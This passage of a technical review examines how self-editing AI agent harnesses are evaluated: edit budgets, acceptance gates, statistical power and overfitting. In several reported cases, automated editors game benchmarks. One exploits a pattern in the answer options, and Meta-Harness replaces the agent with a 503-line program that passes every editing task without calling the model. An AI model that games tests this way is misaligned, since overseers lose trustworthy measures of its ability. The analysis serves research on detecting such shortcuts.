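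AHE requires a more precise prediction. For every edit, the editing agent lists the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break, and the next round tests the list. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), which evolves harnesses for several programming languages and models, uses the same method. Over nine rounds, Lin and colleagues found that 33.7% of the fixes AHE predicted came true, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. The predictions covered 51.4% of all the fixes that occurred, compared with 10.6% for random guesses. AHE predicted regressions less accurately. Only 11.8% of the predicted regressions happened, and the predictions covered only 11.1% of those that did, both about twice the random rate. The regression-risk entry is therefore the least reliable part of an audit record, and using it to choose which old tasks to run again would have missed roughly eight out of nine regressions.

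AHE can make several edits in a round and score them together. When a fix occurs as predicted, a different edit from the same round may have caused it. The prediction is most informative when the round contains only one edit.

### Whether the failure shapes the edit

An audit record relies on the assumption that the failure it lists usefully influenced the edit. One test of that assumption used the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, in which 12 of 145 modifications repaired the failure that prompted them, fewer than chance would predict. For each modification, a reasoning model read the log of one randomly drawn failure and wrote a proposal, with instructions to keep it general. A coding agent then implemented the proposal without seeing the failure.

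Because the failure that prompts each modification is drawn at random, it can be compared fairly with the parent's other failures. Suppose the parent failed 40 tasks and its modified child passes 4 of them. If the choice of failure made no difference, the drawn task had a 4 in 40 chance of being among the four. Adding up these chances over all the modifications gives 16.4 expected repairs of the drawn tasks. The children repaired the failure that prompted them 8.3% of the time and their parents' other failures 11.6% of the time, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0).

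He calculates that the test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen failure, and a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage, which would have roughly doubled the repair rate. A strong link between failure and repair is therefore unlikely in these logs, though a weak one is possible.

Judging from the logs, a score can apparently climb even when edits are not well aimed. In the main run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, a typical modification fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A simulation of the run used edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as widely as those of the real edits. Selection alone produced a median best score of 0.51 in the simulation, compared with 0.50 in the real run. Selection could therefore explain the climb by itself, though that may not be the correct explanation.

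In controlled experiments, He then had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revise its own short set of instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The repairs were targeted. The model fixed the question shown in 14 of 27 revisions, or 51.9%, against 27.4% for its other failures. Yet its overall score fell by 19.0 points on average. Many revisions had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of answers, and more than half of the newly broken answers ran out of room, used the wrong format or had no answer line. When He planted faulty rules in the instructions, so that many failures shared a removable cause, the model fixed the question shown 60.7% of the time, against 24.4% for the others, and the score rose by 5.4 points. A targeted edit raises the score only if it fixes more answers than it breaks, which is easier when failures share a cause.

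A second study kept the target question the same and varied the failure shown to the model. Seeing the target itself, instead of another failure from its category, raised the target's repair rate by 20.0 points for Qwen3-4B (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. Confining each edit to one module reduced the share of previously correct answers that became wrong by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B but increased it by 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini. Eight successive revisions of instructions containing a planted rule improved Qwen3-4B's results on unseen questions by 14.5 points with whole rewrites and 13.3 points with confined edits. On clean instructions, neither method gained a full point. Stronger editors may behave differently, since the controlled studies used small models and the Darwin Gödel Machine logs come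 from models released in 2024.

He also planted faults and compared the model's diagnoses with these known causes. One faulty rule required the agent to write counts in words. The agent obeyed and answered "five", but the scorer was checking for "5" and marked it wrong. Of the 12 diagnoses of such failures, 7 mentioned the rule, and 6 of those 7 wrongly stated that the agent had not followed it, an explanation that would look reasonable in an audit record. None of the 12 revisions undid the rule, and two made it firmer.

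### A readable rule that works for another reason

A wrong explanation can also accompany an edit that raises the score, and then the gate gives no hint of the mistake. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists causal evidence for why a harness edit helped among the field's unfinished work. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, supply some of it, developing an analysis that they introduced in an August blog post, *What evolves when we talk about harness evolution?*

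Their clearest case comes from LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for editing, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This was the right answer all 21 times. SkillOpt added a rule to its skill file to choose this kind of option by default, unless a concrete option matched the strongest known result. The rule is easy to read and sounds like advice on mathematical rigor, but it helped mostly because of how the questions were constructed. AHE and Meta-Harness, a system that rewrites harness code, found the same shortcut. Checking AHE's predictions would not expose it, because a prediction that these questions would change from failures to passes would have come true.

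To separate such shortcuts from reusable improvements, Ding and colleagues score two extra versions. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the final harness uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. The other is the final harness with any detected shortcuts disabled and everything else intact. The total gain then splits into three parts:

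- overfitting = final harness − final harness without shortcuts
- extra computation = original harness with matched computation − original harness
- remainder = final harness without shortcuts − original harness with matched computation

Suppose the original harness scores 50 and the final one scores 70. Suppose also that extra computation raises the original's score to 54, and that removing the final harness's shortcuts lowers its score to 60. Of the 20 points gained, overfitting accounts for 10, extra computation for 4 and everything else for 6.

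Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and editing system, 21 of which had statistically significant gains on the tasks used for editing. On average, overfitting explained 54% of those gains and extra computation explained 14%. In the most extreme case, Meta-Harness replaced the agent in a simulated household with a 503-line program that completed every task used for editing and never called the model. Gains on SWE-bench looked more reusable. One harness there had a general safeguard that warned when an attempted edit had not changed any file, and a narrow one that warned against patches larger than the successful ones in the tasks used for editing. Disabling only the size warning removed 23% of the gain.

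The remainder is an upper limit on reusable improvement. An AI agent, with a human reviewer, looks for the shortcuts, and any they miss stay in the remainder. The remainder also includes any interaction between extra computation and the other changes, because Ding and colleagues measure the effect of extra computation only on the original harness. In two of the SWE-bench combinations, the analysis found no overfitting and no effect of extra computation, yet the final harness did worse than the original on unseen tasks.

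When an edit is small, a builder can often use existing results to test a suspected shortcut by separating the tasks that contain the suspicious pattern from those that don't. One LiveMath harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that offered the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. For the formula rule, the builder could use Excel to calculate the formulas in every saved workbook, then score both versions again. If the gain disappeared, the agent's old formulas were already right, and the rule had only helped the agent pass the checker.

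## What experiments show about limiting edits

Small edits make results easier to explain, but a loop that uses them can still produce a worse agent. To measure how edit size limits affect performance, a builder has to run the same loop with tight and loose limits and hold everything else fixed. SkillOpt's experiments come closest to this.

### SkillOpt with and without a budget

Yang and colleagues trained skill files for three benchmarks: SearchQA (question answering), SpreadsheetBench (changes to workbooks) and LiveMath. GPT-5.5 was both the agent and the proposer. One run removed the edit budget and kept the rest of the loop, including the gate. Other runs varied the budget from 1 to 16 edits. The scores are percentages of test tasks.

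| Edit budget | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 (default, compared with no budget) | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| 4 (default, compared with other budgets) | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |

Removing the budget lowered the three scores by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that any moderate budget beats rewriting without one, but two results in the table contradict this. A budget of 8 scored lower than no budget on spreadsheets, and one of the two runs with a budget of 4 scored lower than no budget on LiveMath.

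Those two runs appear to share every setting, yet their LiveMath scores differ by 4.8 points, more than the drop from removing the budget. The paper doesn't give the test set sizes, but they can be inferred from the scores. Every LiveMath score in the table fits a whole number of correct answers out of 124, which is also the size of the LiveMath test set Ding and colleagues used. The spreadsheet scores fit 280 tasks. On those counts, removing the budget led to five fewer correct answers on each benchmark, and the two default runs differ by six LiveMath questions. With 124 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, before accounting for any variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues report no deliberate repeats.

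The SearchQA result is stronger. The run without a budget scored below all six runs with one. The 400 training questions and the default split imply about 1,400 test questions, which lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points.

The size of the edit budget made little difference, and smaller budgets were not consistently better. The lowest SearchQA score among the budgeted runs came from a budget of 1, and the two highest LiveMath scores came from budgets of 8 and 16. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) treats the budget as the textual counterpart of a trust-region radius, but changing it sixteenfold had no consistent effect. A budget of 16 already constrains the proposer little, so if removing the budget really does lower the score, part of the reason may be that the loop no longer has to rank the proposals and discard the weakest.

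Yang and colleagues also tested a "dynamic" budget, apparently the mode in which the proposer sets its own limit. It scored 85.8, 71.8 and 54.0 on the three benchmarks, worse than no budget on two of them.

All of these runs kept the gate. Yang and colleagues credit the gate with keeping harmful edits from accumulating, but their evidence is that it rejected most proposals and that SkillOpt beat other methods, some of which lack a gate. Their budget experiments therefore measure what a cap adds to a loop that already discards any candidate with a lower selection score. A cap might matter more in a loop without a gate.

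The largest drop in the component tests came from removing both the end-of-epoch guidance and the proposer's long-term notes. The spreadsheet score fell from 77.5 to 55.0, a loss of 63 tasks out of 280. This drop had little to do with the cap, since the end-of-epoch guidance is exempt from it. On the other two benchmarks, the same change lowered scores by less than two points.

Xu bases the case for a cap on early runs without one, not on a controlled comparison. Under the opening cap of 500 added lines, two GLM models added 498 and 496 lines, while two GPT models stayed below the cap throughout. The same cap can therefore restrain one model and hardly affect another, so a builder should check how often it takes effect before crediting it with any benefit.

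A more direct way to vary the size of an edit is to apply only part of a revision that the gate rejected. *EVISKILL* (2026) does this with revisions from Trace2Skill, a method that turns records of past runs into skill edits. GPT-5.5 read the edits in each rejected revision and chose up to three that it judged most promising, always leaving out at least two. Adding the chosen edits to the previous skill without rewording them raised accuracy, so rejecting the whole revision had thrown away useful changes. But accuracy was measured on the training tasks that had prompted the edits. The comparison also mixes the effect of a smaller edit with the effect of GPT-5.5's choices, and only randomly chosen subsets could separate the two.

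### RRSI without its proposal constraints

Xia and colleagues evolved a harness on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and measured its performance on the tasks used for editing. To measure transfer, they also ran it unchanged on three other benchmarks of office and professional tasks. The out-of-distribution score in the table is the average over those three. The last column shows how many million tokens the agent used per attempt.

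| Version | Tasks used for editing | Held-out legal tasks | Out-of-distribution | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No proposal constraints | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No acceptance constraints | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Removing the proposal constraints lowered the out-of-distribution score from 43.6 to 41.9 and raised token use by 11%. The score on the tasks used for editing rose by 0.2 points, within the 0.4 points of noise that Xia and colleagues measured by rerunning the unchanged harness. That score alone would have given no reason to keep the constraints.

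The experiment removed three constraints at once. One was the edit budget, which fell from three edits to one in this experiment. Another was the log of earlier edits and results that the proposer reads. The third was a rule that if the score has not risen by more than the noise over three rounds, one of the round's two candidates must try a part of the harness that no edit has touched. Some of the 1.7 points may therefore come from making the proposer search more widely, and the experiment can't show how much, if any, comes from smaller edits.

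The proposal constraints also seem to help more when the acceptance rules are strict. They added 1.7 points with strict rules, but only 0.7 (from 40.3 to 41.0) when the loop kept the highest-scoring version. Most of the token savings also came from the acceptance rules, since removing them raised token use by 48%.

These differences come from single runs of each reduced version. Xia and colleagues repeated the full RRSI search, and the second harness had an out-of-distribution score of 43.7, almost the same as the first. This suggests that a 1.7-point gap is less likely to arise by chance, but results may vary more from run to run when the search has fewer constraints.

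### One module or the whole harness

Shah and Kathrotia, of Google, compared editing one module of an agent's harness at a time with rewriting the whole harness. They used 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Forty came from SymPy, a mathematics library: 12 for proposing edits, 8 for validation and 20 for testing. The other 20 were also for testing and came from Django, a web framework that played no part in the editing. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its starting harness had 142 lines in four files, which handled context, control, actions and verification.

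| Method | SymPy (of 20) | Django (of 20) | Total (of 40) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 0 | 2 | 114,800 |
| Best of three attempts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 237,600 |
| Text rules only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60,500 |
| Full rewrite | 7 | 10 | 17 | 451,600 |
| One module at a time | 8 | 8 | 16 | 46,700 |

The full rewrite solved 17 of the 40 test tasks (42.5%) and the modular version solved 16 (40.0%). The modular version did slightly better on SymPy, and the rewrite did better on Django, the repository neither had seen. Treating the two results as independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 points in favor of the rewrite to 19 points in favor of the modular version, so the experiment barely distinguishes them on accuracy. Shah and Kathrotia's claim that modular editing outperforms full rewrites relies on token use and on results with a second model.

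The modular version used about a tenth as many tokens as the full rewrite, but the two methods differed in much more than the scope of an edit. The modular edits had to pass a gate and keep token use below 110,000 per task, while the rewrite had to do neither. The modular search was also more thorough, with 100 runs against 24. The rewrite raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 28 and left long outputs in the context, so each further turn used more tokens. When the proposer raised the turn limit to 18 in the modular version, accuracy rose on the tasks used for editing but fell on the validation tasks, and token use exceeded the cap, so the gate rejected the change. The gate and the cap may therefore explain most of the difference in token use. Testing a full rewrite under the same gate and cap would show what modularity itself contributes.

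The row for text rules shows that a limit can be too tight. There the proposer could only add rules to a text file, and its first rule was that the agent must not finish with an empty or untested change. Yet the share of Django runs that ended without verification rose from 15% to 30%. In the modular version the proposer could edit code, so it added a check that blocked the agent from finishing until its changes had passed a test run, and no Django runs ended without verification.

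Wu and colleagues compared edit scopes more closely, using ModularRSI. They evolved the same starting harness on the same 120 tasks in three ways. ModularRSI spent three epochs on each of its five modules and one on combining them, 16 in total. The other two methods spent 16 epochs on the whole harness. One kept the division into modules but could edit all of them together, and the other had no modules. The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results as counts, with three runs per task.

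| Harness | Successful runs (of 267) | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 127 | 52 | 27 |
| Whole harness, no modules | 124 | 57 | 22 |
| All modules together | 118 | 55 | 22 |
| One module at a time, then combined | 140 | 58 | 32 |

Both methods that edited everything at once produced harnesses with fewer successes than the starting version. These harnesses each solved several more tasks at least once, but they were less reliable. ModularRSI increased both the number of successes and the number of tasks solved at least once.

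The published confidence intervals make the harm from broad editing look more certain than it is. For the harness without modules, Wu and colleagues report a change of −1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to −0.7. But their counts imply a standard error of at least 1.3 points, because five more tasks had at least one success and five fewer had three. The narrowest possible interval would therefore run from about −3.8 to +1.5, which includes no change. The gap of 22 successes between editing all modules together and editing them separately is harder to attribute to chance in the evaluation. However, the intervals cover only repeated testing of the finished harnesses, and running the evolution again might have produced different harnesses.

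The broad methods also moved further from the starting harness with the same amount of editing, because they changed one harness for 16 consecutive epochs, while each module went through only three before the final pass. ModularRSI's checks do not compare scores. They check that the code is valid, use a model to review the change for task-specific content, and run two tasks to look for runtime errors. A change that makes the agent somewhat worse can pass all of these, and such changes have more time to accumulate over 16 consecutive epochs. A gate that compared scores might have stopped the decline in the broad methods.

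When Wu and colleagues removed even these limited checks from ModularRSI, successes fell from 140 to 129, only two more than the starting harness achieved. Restricting edits to one module therefore produced little on its own. Successes fell to 135 when they instead removed the comparison of successful and failed runs of the same task, and to 133 when they removed the steps that merge overlapping functions and choose relevant ones for each task.

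### What small steps can miss

Shah and Kathrotia, who favor modular edits, acknowledge that a loop with a single incumbent often stalls in a local optimum, where no small edit improves the current version although a better version exists further away. They say this can happen because an early structural choice constrains later edits or because a repair for one group of tasks breaks another group.

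Suppose the spreadsheet agent's harness was built around the Python library, but running Excel itself would work better. Switching requires a new tool, a different way of saving files, new error handling and new instructions. Making only one of these changes would leave the agent with a mixture of two systems, which would probably score lower than either. A gate that accepts only improvements would reject every step of the switch, however many rounds the loop ran.

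Small edits also tend to preserve the existing procedure, which is a problem when that procedure is wrong. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) uses one kind of edit to keep and build on a workflow that helps the agent, and another to replace a workflow that has no effect or misleads the agent. On 89 tasks, the system earned a mean reward of 73.0% with both kinds of edit, more than with either kind alone. Stopping after one round of edits lowered the reward to 64.0%, because some problems appeared only after an earlier edit had changed how the agent worked. A loop may therefore need to replace workflows as well as make repeated small corrections.

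The simplest remedy is to allow a larger edit when its parts belong together. In RRSI's coding experiment, the first accepted edit combined a check before completion with advice on waiting for long-running jobs, and it added 7 successes in 178 runs. Xia and colleagues present it as a case where a broad early update was justified, though the score alone doesn't establish whether both parts were needed.

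### Keeping an archive of variants

Bundling changes helps only if the proposer can identify in advance which ones belong together. An archive can also help the system escape a local optimum, because it keeps versions that a strict gate would discard. For example, the spreadsheet agent's tool for listing empty cells brought no gain without its instruction, so a gate that rejects ties would discard it. An archive would keep the version with only the tool, and a later round could add the instruction.

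The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working version. *Raven* (2026) sorts candidates by the kind of edit (prompt, knowledge, runtime code or configuration) and by the failure that prompted it, and keeps only the best candidate in each category. A new candidate survives if it fills an empty category or beats the version already there, even if it scores below the best version overall.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Meta-Harness as a search in which the proposer reads the source code, scores and execution records of earlier candidates, then writes a new harness. The proposer can return to an abandoned design or combine ideas from several designs. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which this kind of search stalled near its starting score when the proposer was given only scores or short summaries. Access to the full records and code let it find faults that recurred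 across dozens of runs.

An archive takes more computation to use. Suppose it holds 20 versions and the loop picks one at random as the starting point for each round. The loop would need 20 rounds on average to return to the version with only the tool, which at 100 selection tasks per round is 2,000 runs. With a budget of two edits, the loop could test the tool and the instruction together in 100 runs, if the proposer suggested the pair. Real systems use better selection rules than random choice, but they still spend many runs on versions that never lead to an improvement. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* cites evidence that, once the computation spent on searching is counted, automated harness evolution does not consistently beat simpler uses of the same computation, such as sampling several answers or refining one repeatedly.

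Archives do not prevent overfitting either. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an archive, like a loop with one incumbent, still selects versions by measured performance, so the selected versions can overfit the scored tasks or lose older abilities. Old scores can also become misleading. Shah and Kathrotia warn that when safety or permission rules change, an archive may keep an unsafe version because it scored well before the change, unless someone retests it.

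How much harder an archive makes it to isolate the effect of each edit depends on how the archive produces new versions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each version has one parent, so comparing the two gives an estimate of what that modification did. But the modification may contain several changes, and the final agent inherits a chain of modifications, including harmful ones that a strict gate would have rejected. Two versions on different branches may differ in dozens of ways, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of any one difference.

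In Meta-Harness, a new harness may combine parts of several earlier versions, leaving no single version to compare it with. Suppose a new harness takes its method for shortening long outputs from a version that scored 54 and its completion check from one that scored 55, and scores 58. Subtracting 54 from 58 does not give the value of the completion check, because the new harness may differ from the version that scored 54 in many other ways. Measuring the check's effect requires a test, even if the proposer explains what it borrowed.

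A builder can recover some of this information after the search by removing the final harness's mechanisms one at a time, whichever branch each came from, and rerunning the tasks. With eight mechanisms and 100 tasks, that takes 800 more runs.

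## Setting the acceptance test

The formula rule raised the spreadsheet agent's score from 60 passes to 64 by fixing nine tasks and breaking five. If the rule had done nothing and those 14 results had changed at random, the agent would still have gained four or more passes 21% of the time. An acceptance rule determines how often the incumbent takes on edits that scored higher only by chance, and how many runs are needed to screen them out.

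### The rules in use

SkillOpt, by Yang and colleagues, uses the simple strict gate, which rejects ties. This keeps out rules with no measurable benefit, but it also blocks edits that shorten the file without changing the score, which a builder might well want.

For Self-Harness's two sets of tasks, let Δ_in be the candidate's passes minus the incumbent's on the tasks whose failures the proposer reads, and Δ_ho the same difference on the held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept the candidate only if

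Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

A candidate fails if it gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other, even though the combined total rises by nine. To reduce the effect of chance, Zhang and colleagues run each task twice and apply the rule to each set's total over both attempts. They add that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than pass counts, which do not measure behavior that no task scores.

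RRSI's rule allows for noise and charges for tokens. The noise band, δ, which Xia and colleagues measure by rerunning the unchanged harness, came to 3 passes in 178 attempts on the coding tasks. Every candidate must then satisfy

S(candidate) ≥ S* − δ,

where S* is the best score so far. Since the floor follows the best score and not the latest one, a series of small measured losses can never add up to more than one band.

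A candidate that beats the incumbent by more than δ must also stay within a token limit. On the coding tasks, the tokens used per attempt may grow by 10%, plus 25% for each extra pass. The edit that gained seven passes in the first round could therefore use up to 185% more tokens, and it used 130% more. A gain of δ or less does not count on these tasks, so a candidate with such a gain has to save tokens or introduce a type of component, such as a memory or a subagent, that no accepted edit has used. The loop rejected another first-round candidate that gained three passes and used 26% more tokens. With a fourth pass, even a lucky one, that candidate would have been allowed up to 110% more tokens.

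RRSI also screens each candidate before scoring it. A critic model reads the changed code, not the proposer's explanation, and rejects edits that contain task names, specific answers or other logic that fits only the tasks used for editing. In the coding run it screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright, because the edit changed a component other than the one declared. Either the proposer wrote almost no task-specific logic, or the critic missed it. A builder could find out which by planting a few task-specific edits and counting how many the critic catches.

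*PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for small models that edits the prompt first and turns to the agent's control code only when prompt edits stop helping. A code edit must beat the current version by more than two percentage points and stay within a resource budget. According to the appendix, this comparison uses 12 validation tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so any net gain clears the margin, and a margin of zero or five points would lead to the same decisions. The main text instead describes fresh samples of varying size, on which the margin could matter. The 12-task check is best understood as a quick screen, since PACE follows it with a fuller evaluation and can undo the edit if the score falls.

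Code edits first need an even quicker check that the code runs. Using models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, Ling and colleagues logged 306 proposed code edits, 35 of which would not run. PACE compiles each edit before testing it and forbids changes to the functions that call the model. Code that runs can still be wrong. In one case, the model rewrote a correct procedure as a verification step that left out essential parts of the task, and accuracy fell with no error message. Self-Harness also discards edits that change nothing, which could otherwise pass by luck.

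PACE accepted 187 of the 271 edits that ran, or 69%. A rule that requires strict improvement passes useless edits at most half the time, so some of these edits probably did help on the validation tasks. RRSI accepted four of 32 candidate edits on legal work.

### How often a useless edit passes

Call a task flipped if one version passes it and the other fails. Suppose an edit has no effect, but ten of the 100 selection tasks flip because the model's output varies. Each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. In 252 of them the five gains cancel the five losses. Half of the rest show a net gain, so the probability that the useless edit scores strictly higher is

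(1 − 252/1,024) ÷ 2 = 0.377, or about 38%.

The probability depends slightly on the number of flips. Eleven flips cannot cancel exactly, so the probability becomes 50%. If the number varies because each of the 100 tasks has a 10% chance of flipping, the probability is about 44%.

The table gives the same calculation for other rules, again with exactly ten flips.

| What the gate requires | Chance that a useless edit passes |
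|---|---|
| A score at least equal to the incumbent's | 62% |
| A strictly higher score | 38% |
| No loss on either of two sets and a gain on one (six flips in one set, four in the other) | 33% |
| At least 4 more passes | 17% |
| At least 6 more passes | 5% |

The two-set rule stops few more useless edits than a simple comparison does, although it looks much stricter. It mainly blocks edits that gain on one set and lose on the other. Requiring a margin works better, but it also rejects more edits that help slightly. The fourth row shows roughly what a noise band of three passes would achieve if ten results flipped. If two runs of the same harness differ by three passes, the noise can be that large, and a third run may differ by more.

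The chance of accepting at least one useless edit grows quickly with the number of proposals. If the loop reruns the incumbent for each comparison and every proposed edit is useless, the strict rule has a 61% chance of accepting at least one of the first two edits and a 91% chance of accepting at least one of the first five. On average, it accepts seven or eight out of 20.

If the loop stores the incumbent's score, as SkillOpt does, each useless candidate has to beat the luckiest run so far, and 20 such candidates produce fewer than three acceptances on average. But the stored score becomes too high. An agent that passes 60 tasks on average may have a stored score of 66, and an edit that adds four passes will usually be rejected. Self-Harness avoids this problem by rerunning the incumbent in each round, but it compares several proposals with that one run. If the run was unlucky, several useless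 edits can pass together, and the loop merges them all.

Even a noisy gate accepts helpful edits more often than useless or harmful ones. Suppose each of the 100 tasks has a 15% chance of flipping. The strict rule then accepts about 74% of edits that truly add three passes, 45% of useless edits, and 18% of edits that truly lose three passes. PACE provides some direct evidence that a gate helps. When Ling and colleagues switched off the gate for the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 76.1% to 72.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 88.9% to 88.3%.

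### How many tasks a comparison needs

A builder who wants better odds needs more tasks, and the number follows from a short calculation. For each task, subtract the incumbent's result from the candidate's, which gives +1, 0 or −1. If a share f of the tasks flips, the variance of these differences is roughly f, so the average difference over n tasks has a standard error of √(f/n). A conventional test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, counting both directions, and detects a real effect 80% of the time. For that, the effect d must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

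n = 7.84 × f ÷ d².

| True effect (d) | Tasks that flip (f) | Tasks needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | about 160 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |
| 3 points | 15% | about 1,300 |
| 1 point | 10% | about 7,800 |

In the formula, the effect is a fraction, so 3 percentage points is 0.03. Because the formula squares the effect, halving it quadruples the number of tasks needed if the share of flips stays the same.

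Published gates use far fewer tasks than this. Self-Harness's held-out set on SWE-bench has 33 tasks. If 20% of them flip between pass and fail, one attempt per task can reliably detect only an effect of 22 points or more. A second attempt lowers that to about 15 points, but only if all the flips come from run-to-run variation. Repeating the same tasks cannot average out flips caused by the edit itself fixing some tasks and breaking others.

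This conflicts with the case for small edits. Suppose four edits are each worth 2.5 points and their effects add up. Testing them together, with 20% of tasks flipping, takes about 160 tasks. Testing them separately, with 15% flipping, takes about 1,900 tasks each, or 7,500 in all. The share of tasks that flip does not fall in proportion to the effect, because random flips remain however small the edit is. If the edit budget shrinks over time, the edits in the late rounds are therefore the hardest to verify, even though they are the easiest to explain.

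One remedy is to test an edit on the tasks it should affect. If the formula rule adds three points overall, and the whole gain comes from the 30% of tasks that ask for a calculation, it adds ten points on those tasks. If 20% of them switch between pass and fail, about 160 calculation tasks are enough to detect the gain, instead of 1,300 tasks of every kind. The builder has to choose the subset before looking at the scores, and still needs the other tasks to check for harm. Bundling edits that address the same mechanism also helps, as does using a less noisy measure than pass or fail.

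### Tests for an unlimited stream of edits

Even a large enough test is likely to accept a useless edit if the loop uses it often enough. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one out of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A loop with no planned end will eventually accept one.

The standard remedy is to fix a total error budget and give each decision a share of it. The probability that at least one error occurs cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so if the shares add up to 5%, the chance of ever making a false acceptance is at most 5%. For this to work over an endless stream, the shares must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the k-th decision

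δ_k = δ_0 ÷ (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²),

where δ_0 is the total budget. With δ_0 = 5%, the first decision gets 3.1%, the second 0.61% and the tenth 0.026%. The constant matters: with 2 in place of 3.39, the shares would add up to 1.69 times the budget. Rejections use up shares as well as acceptances, although a proposal that changes nothing uses none.

Looking at results early causes a separate problem. A builder who checks the score after every few tasks and stops as soon as the gain looks significant will make more than the stated 5% of errors, because each look is another chance to be fooled. A confidence sequence allows such checks. It is a range around the measured gain that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the true gain at every sample size at once. In Sengupta's version, the range after n tasks extends on each side of the measured gain by

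(1/n) × √[(ρ + nσ²) × (2 ln(2/δ) + ln((ρ + nσ²)/ρ))].

Here σ bounds how much the differences between the two versions can vary, and the builder chooses ρ to make the range narrowest near an expected number of tasks.

The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and takes the lower end of this range. It then subtracts a penalty for edits that change the conditions under which the agent is judged. By default, the penalty is 0.1 times the distance between the two versions' reward distributions. For pass-or-fail scores, that distance is the difference in pass rates. The candidate passes if the result is at least −0.02, so an edit needs evidence that it does no more than slight harm, not proof of a gain.

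Even so, the requirement is strict. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks, Sengupta's default of σ = 1, and a ρ tuned for 100 tasks, the range for the first decision extends 34 points on each side, so the candidate must gain 36 points to pass. By the tenth decision, a candidate must gain 50. The spreadsheet agent starts from 60%, so its tenth proposal would fail even if it fixed every failing task. The default σ allows for every task's result changing. If only 15% change, a method that estimated the variance from the data could use a narrower range.

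Sengupta tested the gate on its own with GPT-5.5 on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repairs. The gate accepted no edits, yet the run solved 36 tasks, while a control with the same configuration solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, though the design also keeps the best patch from a rejected candidate, which may have helped. The seven-task gap is larger than the five-task gain that Sengupta credits to the full system, which solved 34. The full system ran without the gate because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while the other scheduled components together took about 7.

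The guarantee also depends on conditions that such a loop may violate. Each statistical component has a published proof, but Sengupta leaves open whether the error limit still holds when the agent proposes its own edits and each edit changes the data it will later face. Nobody can estimate the penalty setting with a guarantee, and adaptive reuse of the same tasks weakens the evidence for each new edit. Sengupta accepts that the gate may abstain indefinitely, and it probably will for a builder with a few hundred tasks and edits worth a few points each.

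### A separate confirmation

A less resource-intensive arrangement lets the agent test freely on practice tasks, then requires one confirmation test on tasks it has not used. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that carries out household chores in a text simulation. Their agent edits its own weights, unlike the frozen models in the other experiments, but the acceptance problem is the same.

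Between stretches of work, the agent reads its record and looks for a recurring fault. In the key session, it found that 1,366 of 4,418 steps had produced no action because the model reached its 512-token limit while still reasoning. The agent writes an edit and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. The system labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. When the agent wants to keep an edit, it gets one confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks. It should keep the edit if the fault is clearly less common and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

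The reserved tasks matter because the agent can run many tests before it asks for the confirmation. It ran 13 in the session that produced the kept edit. If the versions compared were equally good, at least one of 13 independent tests would show a gain of more than two standard errors 26% of the time. A single confirmation test would show one about 2% of the time.

Over four sessions the agent kept one edit, a small correction to one weight matrix in one layer. In the confirmation, the share of steps without an action fell by 6.3 percentage points. Fan and colleagues then ran both versions on tasks that had not been used in any session, with 48 random seeds for each task. The edited agent completed 45.2% of them, against 41.6% for the original (95% interval for the gain: 1.9 to 5.2 points). This is good evidence that the edit helped. The paper presents the result as continual self-improvement,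 but the agent kept no further edits in the two sessions that followed.

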